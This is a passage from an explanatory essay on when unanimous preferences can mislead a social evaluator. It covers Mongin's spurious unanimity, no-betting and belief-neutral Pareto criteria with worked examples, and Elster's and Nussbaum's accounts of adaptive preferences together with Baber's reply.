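
Mongin also gives a formal version using expected utility theory, in which a person values an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, then adding the results. Let E be the event that T's businesses take an interest in L. Option a leads to modern life if E occurs and to traditional life if it doesn't, and option b does the reverse. Suppose Lena wants modern life and thinks E is likely, while Tomas wants traditional life and thinks E is unlikely.

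| | Probability of E | Utility of modern life | Utility of traditional life | Expected utility of a | Expected utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tomas | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If p is a person's probability for E, and m and t are her utilities for modern and traditional life, the expected utility of a exceeds that of b by (2p − 1)(m − t). This difference is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Lena and (−0.6) × (−1) = 0.6 for Tomas. Both prefer a to b because their disagreement about the facts offsets their disagreement about what they want.

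Even a small difference in beliefs can produce such a case. Suppose Lena puts the chance of drought at 70 per cent, Tomas puts it at 60 per cent, and both agree that a wheel has an independent 75 per cent chance of stopping on red. Lena then gives "drought and red" a probability of 52.5 per cent and Tomas gives it 45 per cent, so only Lena thinks it is more likely than not. Mongin points out that under Savage's axioms for rational choice, any two people whose probabilities differ at all will disagree about whether some event is more likely than not.

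Voting rules provide a more familiar example. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case in which some voters support an amendment and others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Both sides therefore welcome a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, although at most one of these beliefs can be true.

Lena and Tomas can be described as sharing a reason, since each wants option a because he or she thinks it will probably bring the life he or she hopes for. Mongin accepts that people who disagree on one description of their reasons may agree on another. He describes reasons in terms of probabilities and utilities because expected utility theory offers no other grounds for a preference. The shared description also gives the evaluator little help, because option a will bring about the life Lena hopes for or the life Tomas hopes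 for, but not both.

### Conflicting reasons without uncertainty

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge is certain to end the old way of life and to make life more convenient for the poor. A group he calls the cynics wants the old way of life to end but regrets the convenience, because poor people who are better off may demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists welcome the convenience and regret the loss of the old way of life. The numbers below are one way to fill in his example.

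| | End of the old way of life | Convenience for the poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Sentimentalists | −2 | +5 | +3 |

Both groups support the bridge, although each would remove the consequence the other likes best. Mongin argues that the evaluator must decide for herself whether these consequences are good or bad, because the Pareto principle does not determine this.

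This argument is weaker than the one about conflicting beliefs. When Lena and Tomas choose option a, one of them is sure to be disappointed, but the cynics and the sentimentalists both get what they expect. If the numbers measure wellbeing, the bridge makes every life in L go better, and welfare-Pareto supports it whatever people's reasons are. Mongin's argument is more convincing if the numbers measure opinions about what kind of country L should be. The evaluator then has two incompatible opinions to consider, and she can't work out which is right from the fact that both favour the bridge.

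### Why Bayesian preferences do not combine

Mongin compares his argument with an impossibility theorem about Bayesians, people who maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. Suppose the evaluator and everyone in the group are Bayesians, and the evaluator has a single probability for each event and a single utility for each outcome. If people's probabilities and utilities differ enough, weak preference-Pareto forces her to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and she cannot satisfy strong preference-Pareto.

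Suppose Lena and Tomas each care only about their own wages, and the evaluator ranks options by adding up their expected utilities. A raise that depends on E counts for 0.8 of a certain raise if it goes to Lena, whose probability for E is 0.8, but only 0.2 if it goes to Tomas, whose probability is 0.2. The evaluator therefore treats E as likely when evaluating Lena's wages and as unlikely when evaluating Tomas's. No single probability fits both, so she is not a Bayesian. Giving one of them more weight doesn't help unless the other gets none.

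The theorem implies that we must give up either the Pareto principle or the requirement that the evaluator be a Bayesian. Most writers give up the Pareto principle, but they then need to argue that an evaluator must be a Bayesian. Mongin's argument from spurious unanimity does not depend on this premise, because it rests only on his claims about the evaluator's reasons. His argument is less precise than the theorem, but it also applies when there is no uncertainty.

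The proof of the theorem applies the Pareto principle to at least one case of genuine agreement and at least one case of spurious agreement. Mongin therefore considers a restricted principle, under which a unanimous preference binds the evaluator if and only if people also rank the relevant probabilities and utilities the same way. This restriction avoids the impossibility, and the evaluator no longer has to copy anyone. But Mongin rejects this principle too, because of an example about an urn.

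### The urn

Suppose an urn contains 10 white balls and 90 black ones. Hana and Idris each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The evaluator knows what is in the urn but does not see either draw. She must choose between two options, Even and Odd. Even pays Hana and Idris $100 each if they drew no white balls or two between them. Odd pays them $100 each if they drew exactly one.

Hana and Idris both tell the evaluator that they prefer Odd, and each puts the chance of an even number at 10 per cent. They hold the same belief about this event and both want the money, so their agreement is not spurious. But the evaluator can work out that each drew a white ball. If Hana had drawn a black one, she would have thought an even number 90 per cent likely, because Idris would probably have drawn a black ball too. The same reasoning applies to Idris. Since both balls are white, Even is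 certain to pay and Odd is certain not to.

Each of them has reasoned correctly from what he or she knows, but if they heard each other's answers, both would switch to Even. The example therefore depends on people not having shared their private information. This is common, because an evaluator who surveys a population rarely lets everyone hear everyone else's evidence first.

Mongin uses the urn example to argue against the principle that an evaluator should think one event more likely than another whenever everyone else does. He then proves that a Bayesian evaluator who accepts his restricted Pareto principle must also accept this principle about likelihood, so even genuine agreement can mislead her.

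An evaluator might also distrust agreement because of how people reached it. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), all the experts value an investment at 100, but their beliefs about it differ widely. A decision-maker may take these differences as a sign that none of the experts is reliable, and choose a safe option instead.

### The pillow bet

Spurious agreement can also destroy things of value. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012) retells a story in which the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson argued over what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90 per cent sure that the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90 per cent sure it was synthetic. They agreed that whoever was wrong would pay the other $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and they would split the $50 cost of a new one.

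Each man expects to gain $55. Brunnermeier and colleagues calculate this in their slides as 90 per cent of $100, minus 10 per cent of $100, minus $25 for half a pillow. Preference-Pareto therefore ranks the bet above not betting. The table shows what each man gains or loses.

| | Stiglitz | Wilson | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filling is natural | +$75 | −$125 | −$50 |
| The filling is synthetic | −$125 | +$75 | −$50 |
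| Expected result, by Stiglitz's belief | +$55 | −$105 | −$50 |
| Expected result, by Wilson's belief | −$105 | +$55 | −$50 |

The men's expectations add up to a gain of $110, but this total combines Stiglitz's result under his belief with Wilson's result under the opposite belief. Under any single belief, they lose $50 between them.

The two men may have enjoyed the bet enough to justify the cost of a pillow. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in a later version of the paper, suggest that a planner could ask them. If each man bet because he expected to win, at least one of them was overconfident, and the planner can know this without knowing which one.

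### No-betting-Pareto

It would be too strict to ignore unanimous preferences whenever people's beliefs differ, because people who disagree can still have good reasons to trade. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates such trades from bets. An option f ranks above an option g if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone affected by the change prefers f to g.
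2. There is at least one belief that, if everyone affected held it, would give each of them a higher expected utility from f than from g.

Nobody needs to hold the belief in the second condition. The condition requires only that everyone could favour the change without contradicting each other.

In their example, Ann and Bill have $1 each and care only about how much money they can expect. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't. Each expects to have $1.33, so both prefer to bet. But Ann can expect to gain only if the chance of a high price is above one half, and Bill only if it is below one half. No single belief would make both of them favour the bet, so the bet fails the test.

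In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million. It will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, but he offers to pay the $1 million in return for half of the $9 million profit. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) works out when this deal is worthwhile. Agnes cannot lose, so she favours it if there is any chance of success. Barry gains $4.5 million or loses $1 million, so he expects to gain if the chance of success is above 1/5.5, or about 18 per cent. The deal passes the paper's test because both would expect to gain under any shared belief above that figure. Mongin's restricted principle would not count their agreement as binding, because they disagree about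 whether success is more likely than failure.

Pure bets, in which people start with fixed amounts of money and only move it among themselves, always fail the test. Under any single belief, their expected gains and losses add up to zero, so they cannot all expect to gain. Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people, the weighted sum of their utilities rises in at least one state of the world. With equal weights, the two men in the pillow bet together lose $50 whatever the filling is, so no shared belief could make both of them favour the bet.

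A regulator could therefore apply the test without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine requiring a pension fund and a bank to show an authority at least one belief under which both would gain from a large trade. They think such a rule would best suit institutions that manage other people's money.

### Are beliefs different from tastes?

The test treats disagreements about facts differently from differences in taste. Suppose two people have one apple and one banana each. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the other likes bananas twice as much. If each swaps the fruit they like less for the one they like more, both end up with two pieces of their preferred fruit. This trade is mathematically the same as the oil bet, with apples replacing money when the price is high and bananas replacing it when the price is low. Gilboa and colleagues accept the fruit trade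 but reject the bet, because tastes cannot be mistaken, while at least one of the two beliefs about oil must be wrong.

Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. On one interpretation, neither number stands for anything in the person's mind, so someone could object that it is a confusion to call either one mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues reply that people argue about probabilities and ask experts for them, but nobody asks an expert whether to like apples. An example from Gayer and colleagues supports this reply. Selling someone a ring for $100 isn't troubling if she buys it because she finds it beautiful, but it is much more troubling if she buys it because she thinks it can foretell the future and the seller, who doesn't believe this, would keep the ring if he did.

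### What the no-betting test allows

Mongin's bridge can pass the test. Suppose Lena gives a utility of 0 to life without the bridge, 1 to traditional life with it and 10 to modern life. She gains from the bridge whether or not T's businesses come. Tomas gives 8 to life without the bridge, 10 to traditional life with it and 0 to modern life, so he favours the bridge if the chance of modernisation is below 20 per cent. If they both put that chance at 10 per cent, both would want the bridge. The bridge therefore passes, even though Lena actually wants it because she expects modernisation and Tomas does not. For Mongin their agreement is still spurious, because he asks what people's reasons are, whereas Gilboa and colleagues ask only whether compatible reasons are possible.

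Two changes that each pass the test can also combine into one that fails it. Gayer and colleagues prove this in general, and the figures below give an example. Ann is 90 per cent sure that the summer will be wet, and Bill is 90 per cent sure that it will be dry. They consider two ventures.

| | If wet | If dry | Expects to gain if the chance of a wet summer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First venture, Ann | +$3 | −$1 | above 25% |
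| First venture, Bill | −$7 | +$3 | below 30% |
| Second venture, Ann | +$3 | −$7 | above 70% |
| Second venture, Bill | −$1 | +$3 | below 75% |
| Both ventures, Ann | +$6 | −$8 | above 57% |
| Both ventures, Bill | −$8 | +$6 | below 43% |

Each venture passes, because a shared belief of 27 per cent supports the first and one of 72 per cent supports the second. Together, the two ventures leave Ann and Bill $2 poorer whatever the weather, just as the pillow bet left the two economists poorer whatever the filling. Gayer and colleagues show that a series of approved steps cannot add up to a bet if every step only redistributes existing wealth, but many investments do more than redistribute wealth.

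They also define a stricter test, which requires that each person stand to gain according to everyone's beliefs. Agnes's company passes, since both she and Barry think its chance of success is above 18 per cent. Another founder, Ada, will have to work sixteen hours a day for three years and hardly see her children. Her investor, Babbage, thinks her company has a 30 per cent chance of success, which he considers high enough to justify his investment but not her sacrifice. The deal passes the no-betting test, because both would gain if Ada's optimism were correct, but it fails the stricter one.

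### Belief-neutral efficiency

The no-betting test does not rank the pillow bet above no bet. Because both men prefer the bet, it does not rank no bet higher either. Brunnermeier and colleagues want to be able to call the bet bad. They start from a set of reasonable beliefs, which normally contains each person's belief and every mixture of those beliefs. For the pillow, the set is every probability of a natural filling from 10 to 90 per cent.

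An arrangement is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The planner applies each belief to everyone, and the alternative may vary from one belief to another. An arrangement is belief-neutral efficient if there is no such alternative under any reasonable belief.

Under Stiglitz's belief, the bet gives him an expected gain of $55 and Wilson an expected loss of $105. If Wilson instead gave him $55 and they left the pillow alone, Stiglitz would do as well and Wilson would save $50. Under a belief of 50 per cent, each man's expected loss is $25, so both would do better not to bet. Some such alternative exists for every reasonable belief, because the bet always wastes a pillow. Not betting is belief-neutral efficient, so the planner has a reason to prefer it.

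If Ann and Bill care only about expected money, the oil bet is efficient whichever belief is used to judge it, because it only changes how $2 is divided between them. If they disliked risk, the bet would be inefficient, because it would replace a certain dollar for each of them with a gamble.

The criterion is sometimes inconclusive. Brunnermeier and colleagues imagine that Wilson is 90 per cent sure the pillow contains poison, and that removing a poisonous pillow would bring a $100 benefit instead of a $50 cost. Opening the pillow then has an expected total value of −$35 under Stiglitz's belief but $85 under Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to interfere in such cases.

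This criterion departs further from preference-Pareto than the no-betting test does, because it ignores what people expect given their own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues call it paternalistic and limit it to cases where the planner knows that some beliefs are distorted. It comes close to applying welfare-Pareto without assuming what the facts are.

### Belief-consistent Pareto

In *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, Qu (2017) objects that the no-betting test allows too many hypothetical beliefs. Qu changes the pillow story to include three possible fillings. Alice and Bob agree on a 10 per cent chance of goose down, which would make the pillow a valuable limited edition. Alice thinks the filling is probably polyester, and Bob thinks it is probably ordinary feathers.

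If the pillow is a limited edition, they will split its $90 price and resell it for $150, so each will gain $30. Otherwise they will cut it open, and whoever is wrong will pay the full $90 for the pillow and give the other person $10.

| | Goose down | Feathers | Polyester | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's probabilities | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Alice's result | +$30 | −$100 | +$10 | +$1 |
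| Bob's probabilities | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Bob's result | +$30 | +$10 | −$100 | +$1 |

Both prefer the bet. It also passes the no-betting test, because under a shared belief that gave goose down a probability of 0.7, feathers 0.2 and polyester 0.1, Alice would expect to gain $2 and Bob $13. But both actually give goose down a probability of only 0.1, and belief-consistent Pareto requires the shared belief to keep every probability on which everyone involved already agrees. Their expected results then add up to 0.1 × $60 − 0.9 × $90, or −$75, so at least one of them must expect a loss and the bet fails this test.

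Gilboa and colleagues defend the wider choice of beliefs because once people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the others might be too, even on points where everyone agrees. But they admit that their test then depends on which possibilities an evaluator lists. If the evaluator added a state in which a bet brought everyone eternal bliss, the bet would pass, even if everyone gave that state a probability of zero. Qu's condition prevents this, since the shared belief would also have to give that state a probability of zero.

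The urn creates the opposite problem for Qu. Hana and Idris agree that the chance of an even number is 10 per cent, so the shared belief must also put it at 10 per cent, although the evaluator can tell that the number is even. The table compares the tests, and its last column shows which option has the higher sum of everyone's expected utilities under every reasonable belief.

| Case | Preference-Pareto | No-betting-Pareto | Belief-consistent Pareto | Belief-neutral total |
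|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil bet | Bet | No ranking | No ranking | Equal |
| Pillow bet | Bet | No ranking | No ranking | No bet |
| Agnes's company | Deal | Deal | Deal | Deal |
| Pillow with three fillings | Bet | Bet | No ranking | No bet |
| Urn | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd |

All four tests give the wrong option in the last row. They use people's beliefs as stated, but the evaluator can learn more from Hana's and Idris's answers than either of them knows.

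### People without precise probabilities

Recent work considers people who cannot assign an exact probability to an event. Someone might think that the chance of a high oil price is between 50 and 70 per cent, and prefer a trade only if it looks better at every probability in that range. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) describes an earlier result by Eric Danan and colleagues about such people. A planner who obeys the Pareto principle may use only probabilities that lie in the range of every person whose preferences she counts. If Ann's range is 50 to 70 per cent and Bill's is 40 to 60, the planner can use 50 to 60. If their ranges do not overlap, she must ignore either Ann's preferences or Bill's.

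Nakamura proves that overlapping ranges are not enough to avoid the impossibility when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. Suppose Ann finds 60 per cent most plausible and Bill finds 55 per cent most plausible, though neither rules out the other's figure. A planner who obeys the Pareto principle must still give one of them no weight. The planner can give everyone some weight only if there is some probability that they all find most plausible.

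People with imprecise beliefs often have no opinion about which of two options is better. Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) tests a unanimity principle that also takes account of people who have not expressed an opinion. The principle leads to another impossibility, which they trace to spurious unanimity even among people who consider the same range of probabilities. When they weaken the principle to exclude such cases, society must keep every combination of probabilities that its members find plausible.

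Other repairs make the planner's beliefs a mixture of everyone else's. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Dov Samet proposed in 2004 that unanimity should bind only when people agree on the relevant probabilities, and they showed that the planner must then average people's probabilities as well as their utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports a similar result for imprecise beliefs, in which a weaker Pareto principle limits society's probabilities to mixtures of individual ones. The urn example counts against these results as well, because any mixture of Hana's 10 per cent and Idris's 10 per cent is 10 per cent, while the correct probability is 100 per cent.

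The no-betting test also needs adjusting for people without precise probabilities. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (Gilboa and Samuelson 2022) argues that such people may have good reasons for trades that no single probability would justify. The revised test allows a trade if a shared set of probabilities could justify it when each person judges an option by its lowest expected utility across that set.

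### Before and after the outcome is known

Some economists prefer to apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes, using what people prefer once they know how things turned out (ex post) rather than what they prefer beforehand (ex ante). Stiglitz and Wilson both want the bet ex ante. Ex post, one of them is $75 richer and the other $125 poorer, so they no longer agree, and the ex post principle does not rank the bet above leaving the pillow alone.

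Members of the ex post school, including the economist Peter Hammond, still want to guide decisions made under uncertainty. Their evaluator builds a utility function for society from people's preferences over outcomes, then calculates expected utility using her own probabilities. If she values each man's money equally, she rejects the pillow bet whatever she believes about the filling, because their total money falls by $50 either way.

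Mongin thinks this approach is incomplete because it does not explain where the evaluator should get her probabilities. At best, its supporters tell her to consider all relevant information. This allows her to choose Even in the urn example. But she learns which option will pay only from Hana and Idris's ex ante preferences, so she cannot disregard them altogether.

It is also unclear when an outcome is final. Lena and Tomas may still disagree, after modern life arrives in L, about what it will do to people's health or to their children's prospects. Every outcome is partly a gamble on further outcomes, so an evaluator who ignores preferences about gambles may never be able to apply the principle. Mongin finds this criticism powerful and credits it to Broome and others. He suggests that the ex post school's real concern is whether people's probabilities agree, since its members don't object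 to ex ante Pareto when everyone accepts the same probabilities.

### Errors that everyone shares

These tests check for conflict between people's beliefs, so they cannot detect a shared error. The villagers all believe that well A is clean, and they would all gain from choosing it according to that belief, so it passes the no-betting test. When everyone has the same belief, this test is essentially ordinary ex ante Pareto. Belief-consistent Pareto also favors well A, because it requires the evaluator to keep the villagers' shared belief.

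The belief-neutral criterion fails for the same reason, because a mixture of identical beliefs is just that belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may miss losses from mistakes that everyone makes. They write in their 2012 paper that before the financial crisis most investors thought a fall in house prices of more than 20 per cent was unrealistic. If the buyers, sellers and lenders in a housing market all believe this, none of these tests will rule out loans that depend on it.

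The 2014 version of the paper allows a planner with better information to add other beliefs to the reasonable set. If the nurse's report persuades her that well A is poisonous, she can use that belief in place of the villagers'. But she is then relying on her own judgement of the evidence instead of a disagreement among the people concerned.

### Whose probabilities define expected wellbeing?

Welfare-Pareto does not avoid this problem. Applying it when outcomes are uncertain requires a definition of "better for". One natural definition is that x is better for a person than y if x gives her more expected wellbeing, which is the sum of p(s) × w(s) over all possible states s, where p(s) is the probability of state s and w(s) is her wellbeing in that state. This definition does not specify whose probabilities to use.

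Suppose wellbeing rises in step with money. If the evaluator uses each man's own probabilities, the pillow bet gives both Stiglitz and Wilson more expected wellbeing. Welfare-Pareto then ranks the bet higher, as preference-Pareto does, even though neither man is mistaken about what is good for him.

If the evaluator uses one probability p of a natural filling for both men, Stiglitz expects 200p − 125 dollars and Wilson expects 75 − 200p. Both lose when p is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent, so not betting is better for everyone. For any other p, one of them gains or breaks even while the other loses, and welfare-Pareto does not rank the options. Because no value of p makes the bet better for both, using a single probability rules out spurious unanimity, but the ranking still depends on which p she chooses.

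She could avoid probabilities by ranking x above y only if x makes everyone better off in every possible state. This rule would be hard to dispute, but it would seldom apply. It would not even rank a safe well above one that may contain arsenic if the safe well is farther away, because the villagers would be better off with the nearer well in the state where it is clean.

Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that even with a single set of probabilities, a person's prospects can depend on how the evaluator describes that person. Suppose Kim and Lee will each have a wellbeing of 4 under one policy. Under a second policy, the older of them will have 9 and the younger 0, and the evaluator thinks each is equally likely to be the older. Kim and Lee each have an expected wellbeing of 4.5 under the second policy, so it seems better for both. But if the evaluator thinks of them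 as "the older" and "the younger", the second policy is better for one and worse for the other, and welfare-Pareto does not rank the policies.

Mahtani later suggested a remedy called supervaluation, on which a ranking holds only if it holds under every acceptable way of describing people. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, a reply to her 2024 book *Objects of Credence*, objects that this remedy would rule out lotteries as a fair way to allocate goods. If Kim and Lee toss a coin for a single dose of medicine, each has an equal chance of getting it, but, according to this objection, supervaluation cannot recognise this as a reason for the toss.

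## Preferences adapted to deprivation

Unanimity can mislead even when nobody is wrong about the facts, because people who have long gone without something may stop wanting it. The social theorist Jon Elster named such preferences "adaptive" in his essay *Sour grapes* (1982) and developed the idea in a book with the same title (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

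Elster asks why a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants if people tend to adjust their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox in the fable, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he won't get any.

### Sour grapes and character planning

The fox changes his mind without noticing why. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, compares this with what Elster calls character planning, in which a person recognises her limits and deliberately adjusts her wants to fit them. A runner who injures her knee is planning her character if she takes up swimming and trains herself to enjoy it. If she instead comes to think that running was always dull, without realising that the injury changed her mind, her preference is adaptive in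 Elster's sense. Elster adds that character planners tend to come to value more highly what they can have, while people like the fox usually downgrade what they can't have, often by more than they need to.

Elster thinks that the fox's kind of change undermines autonomy and that character planning does not. Colburn agrees but finds the difference hard to explain. The fox's change is unconscious, but that alone can't explain the difference, because most preferences form unconsciously, including the wish to eat or sleep. It is also not enough for a person's wants to match her higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. In an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband would rather not wash the dishes, but wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. She does not seem more autonomous if she succeeds in getting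 rid of them.

Colburn's own explanation is "covert influence", meaning that a preference lacks independence if the person necessarily doesn't know its true explanation. The fox, for example, could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he saw that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them.

Other writers use the term more broadly, for people whose hopes have shrunk under hardship. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes Sen's remark that a hungry, sick and homeless person can still be happy if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), is concerned with preferences that habit, fear, low expectations and injustice have deformed. The philosopher Serene Khader offers a more exact definition in a 2011 book, which refers to "basic flourishing", a minimal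 idea of a good life. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive" in a technical sense, for preferences that lean towards whatever a person already has.)

| Writer | When is a preference adaptive? | Does this depend on what is good for the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | She has unconsciously lowered the value she places on something out of reach | No |
| Sen | Hardship has taught her to want little and be pleased with little | Yes |
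| Nussbaum | Injustice, fear, ignorance or habit has left her not wanting something central to a decent life | Yes |
| Khader | It conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it in bad conditions, and she would probably not have formed it in better ones | Yes |

An evaluator could apply Elster's definition by studying how a preference came about, without deciding what is good for anyone. But the definition covers harmless cases, such as a runner who loses interest in running, and misses some harmful ones, such as a girl who has not downgraded anything because she never thought of going to school. The broader definitions include her, but to use them the evaluator must already know something about what makes a life go well, and could use that knowledge to apply welfare-Pareto directly.

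### Two effects on preference-Pareto

Nussbaum describes talking with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. Their village had no reliable clean water, but they had apparently never been angry about this, and did not think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. The government then ran an awareness programme, and the women began to wash more often, keep flies off their food, and demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

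Suppose that before the programme, a charity had offered the village a free tap with clean water, which would have made each of these women healthier and affected no one else. If they had all been indifferent, strong preference-Pareto would have ranked having the tap and not having it as equally good. If they had all preferred to go without the tap, even the weak form would have ranked not having it higher.

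Adaptation can also hide a loss. Suppose a town has a few secondary school places for girls, but the headmaster has always turned girls away, and they no longer want to go. The town cuts the places and spends the small saving on a better chair for its clerk. The clerk is pleased, and everyone else, including the girls, is indifferent.

| Change | People's preferences | Weak preference-Pareto | Strong preference-Pareto | Welfare-Pareto |
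|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the tap | All the women are indifferent | No ranking | Equally good | Tap is better |
| Install the tap | All the women prefer to do without it | No tap is better | No tap is better | Tap is better |
| Close the school places | The clerk is in favour and everyone else is indifferent | No ranking | Closing them is better | No ranking |

The school example is more disturbing because the headmaster's refusals helped produce the indifference that now makes closing the places look harmless. If he had admitted girls from the start, they might have objected to the closure, and preference-Pareto would then not have favoured the clerk's chair.

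### Nussbaum's argument

Nussbaum also describes two women, Vasanti and Jayamma. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but saw it as part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children. She did not complain about how the kiln or her husband treated her.

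Nussbaum's target is "subjective welfarism", the view that social choice should combine all existing preferences and treat them alike. Her argument has five steps:

1. Injustice, fear, habit and low expectations influence what people want, even for themselves.
2. Subjective welfarism gives preferences formed in this way the same standing as any others.
3. It therefore treats deprived people's acceptance of an arrangement as a reason to keep it. Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she has accepted them.
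4. Basic political principles must allow people to criticise unjust institutions, including institutions whose victims have accepted them.
5. Existing preferences are therefore an inadequate basis for those principles.

The conclusion concerns fundamental principles, such as those in a constitution, and Nussbaum allows that preferences may be valuable guides elsewhere. But she thinks they are also a poor measure of people's quality of life, for the same reasons.

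Preference-Pareto is much weaker than subjective welfarism, because it applies only when nobody disagrees. If Jayamma had demanded equal pay, the kiln owner would presumably have objected, and the principle would not have ranked the two wage systems. So she loses no support from preference-Pareto by accepting unequal pay. The argument applies more directly to the tap, since clean water would make the women better off at nobody else's expense, and only their lack of interest prevents agreement.

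Nussbaum also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, the view that people's desires are irrelevant to whether something is good. She thinks it matters that the women of Andhra Pradesh like the changes and would not choose to go back. Her approach begins with a list of central capabilities, things that people should be able to do and be. She justifies the list mainly by independent argument, but people's desires help her draw it up and give it some further support.

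### How common is adaptation?

The first step is partly empirical. The best-known evidence is a survey of an area near Calcutta that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Sen used these figures in 1984, and Nussbaum repeated them in a passage quoted in *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of Pomona College course notes. The figures probably come from the survey that Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*.

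Widowers were therefore about eighteen times as likely as widows to report poor or indifferent health. Nussbaum calls this a striking contrast with the widows' real situation, because widows tend to be particularly badly off in health and nutrition. But that general tendency does not establish how ill these women were. They may also have had reasons for their answers besides low expectations. Notes from a class at Pomona College record a warning against taking the figures at face value, because the women may have had other priorities.

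The survey did not ask the widows what they preferred. Even if they underestimated how ill they were when they reported their health, they may still have wanted a doctor to visit. The figures are therefore better evidence against measuring wellbeing by what people report than against relying on their preferences.

Newer research looks at aspirations more directly. Robeyns describes a 2009 analysis by Tania Burchardt of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born that year. Burchardt found that people's aspirations depended on their social background and experience. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to do so. Poorer teenagers may have learned to want less schooling, or they may have wanted it just as much but their families needed the wages more.

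David Clark discussed the evidence from development studies in the same year and concluded that it was hard to interpret and gave only limited support to claims about adaptation. Robeyns accepts that adaptation is real but warns against seeing it where it doesn't exist.

Surveys about domestic violence raise a similar difficulty. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, cites figures from 19 countries in which at least a third of women agreed that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. In Rwanda, 96 per cent of women did. But acceptance can fall quickly. Between 2003 and 2013, it fell from 44 to 21 per cent among women in Nigeria, and over a similar period from 39 to 10 per cent in Benin. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice, whereas women in paid work were often no less likely to accept it than other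 women.

The surveys asked whether a husband "is justified" in hitting his wife in various situations. Baber suspects that many women understood this as a question about local rules, and answered as someone might state the penalty for speeding without approving of it. If so, education would change their answers by showing them that other places have different rules. Nussbaum could reply that some women really had come to accept the practice and later changed their minds. National percentages from two different years can't settle this, because they don't track individual women's views.

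### Making the best of bad options

Baber's main objection is that the women in Nussbaum's stories never preferred deprivation. Each chose the best of the options she believed she had. The table gives Baber's account of what they and the fox would prefer, from best to worst.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox | Grapes and no frustration | No grapes and no frustration | No grapes and frustration |
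| Jayamma | A better job and no frustration | Her present job and no frustration | Her present job and frustration |
| Vasanti | A home and no beatings | A home and occasional beatings | No home and no beatings |

All three settle for the middle option because they think the best one is impossible. Vasanti was wrong about this. She expected to end up on the street if she left her husband, but her family broke with custom and took her back. She left once she had somewhere to go, which Baber takes as evidence that she had wanted a life without beatings all along.

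This argument depends on distinguishing preference from desire. Jayamma may feel no desire for a better job, but in Baber's sense she prefers one if she would choose it when well informed and able to get it. Someone can have such a preference without knowing it. A student who has never heard of Sanskrit might sign up for Spanish, although she would choose Sanskrit if she knew about it.

Baber compares Jayamma with a dieter who has stopped craving cheese. The dieter no longer feels regret at the cheese counter, but she would be better off still if someone invented a convincing low-calorie Stilton. Similarly, losing the desire for a better job spares Jayamma some frustration but leaves her preference for one unsatisfied.

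For contrast, Baber describes a case where people's preferences probably did change. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, several hostages became attached to their captors, and one begged the prime minister to let her leave with them. The women of Andhra Pradesh didn't turn down help in this way. Nussbaum reports nothing to suggest that they had ever liked dirty water, and Baber thinks the programme only taught them that they could get something better.

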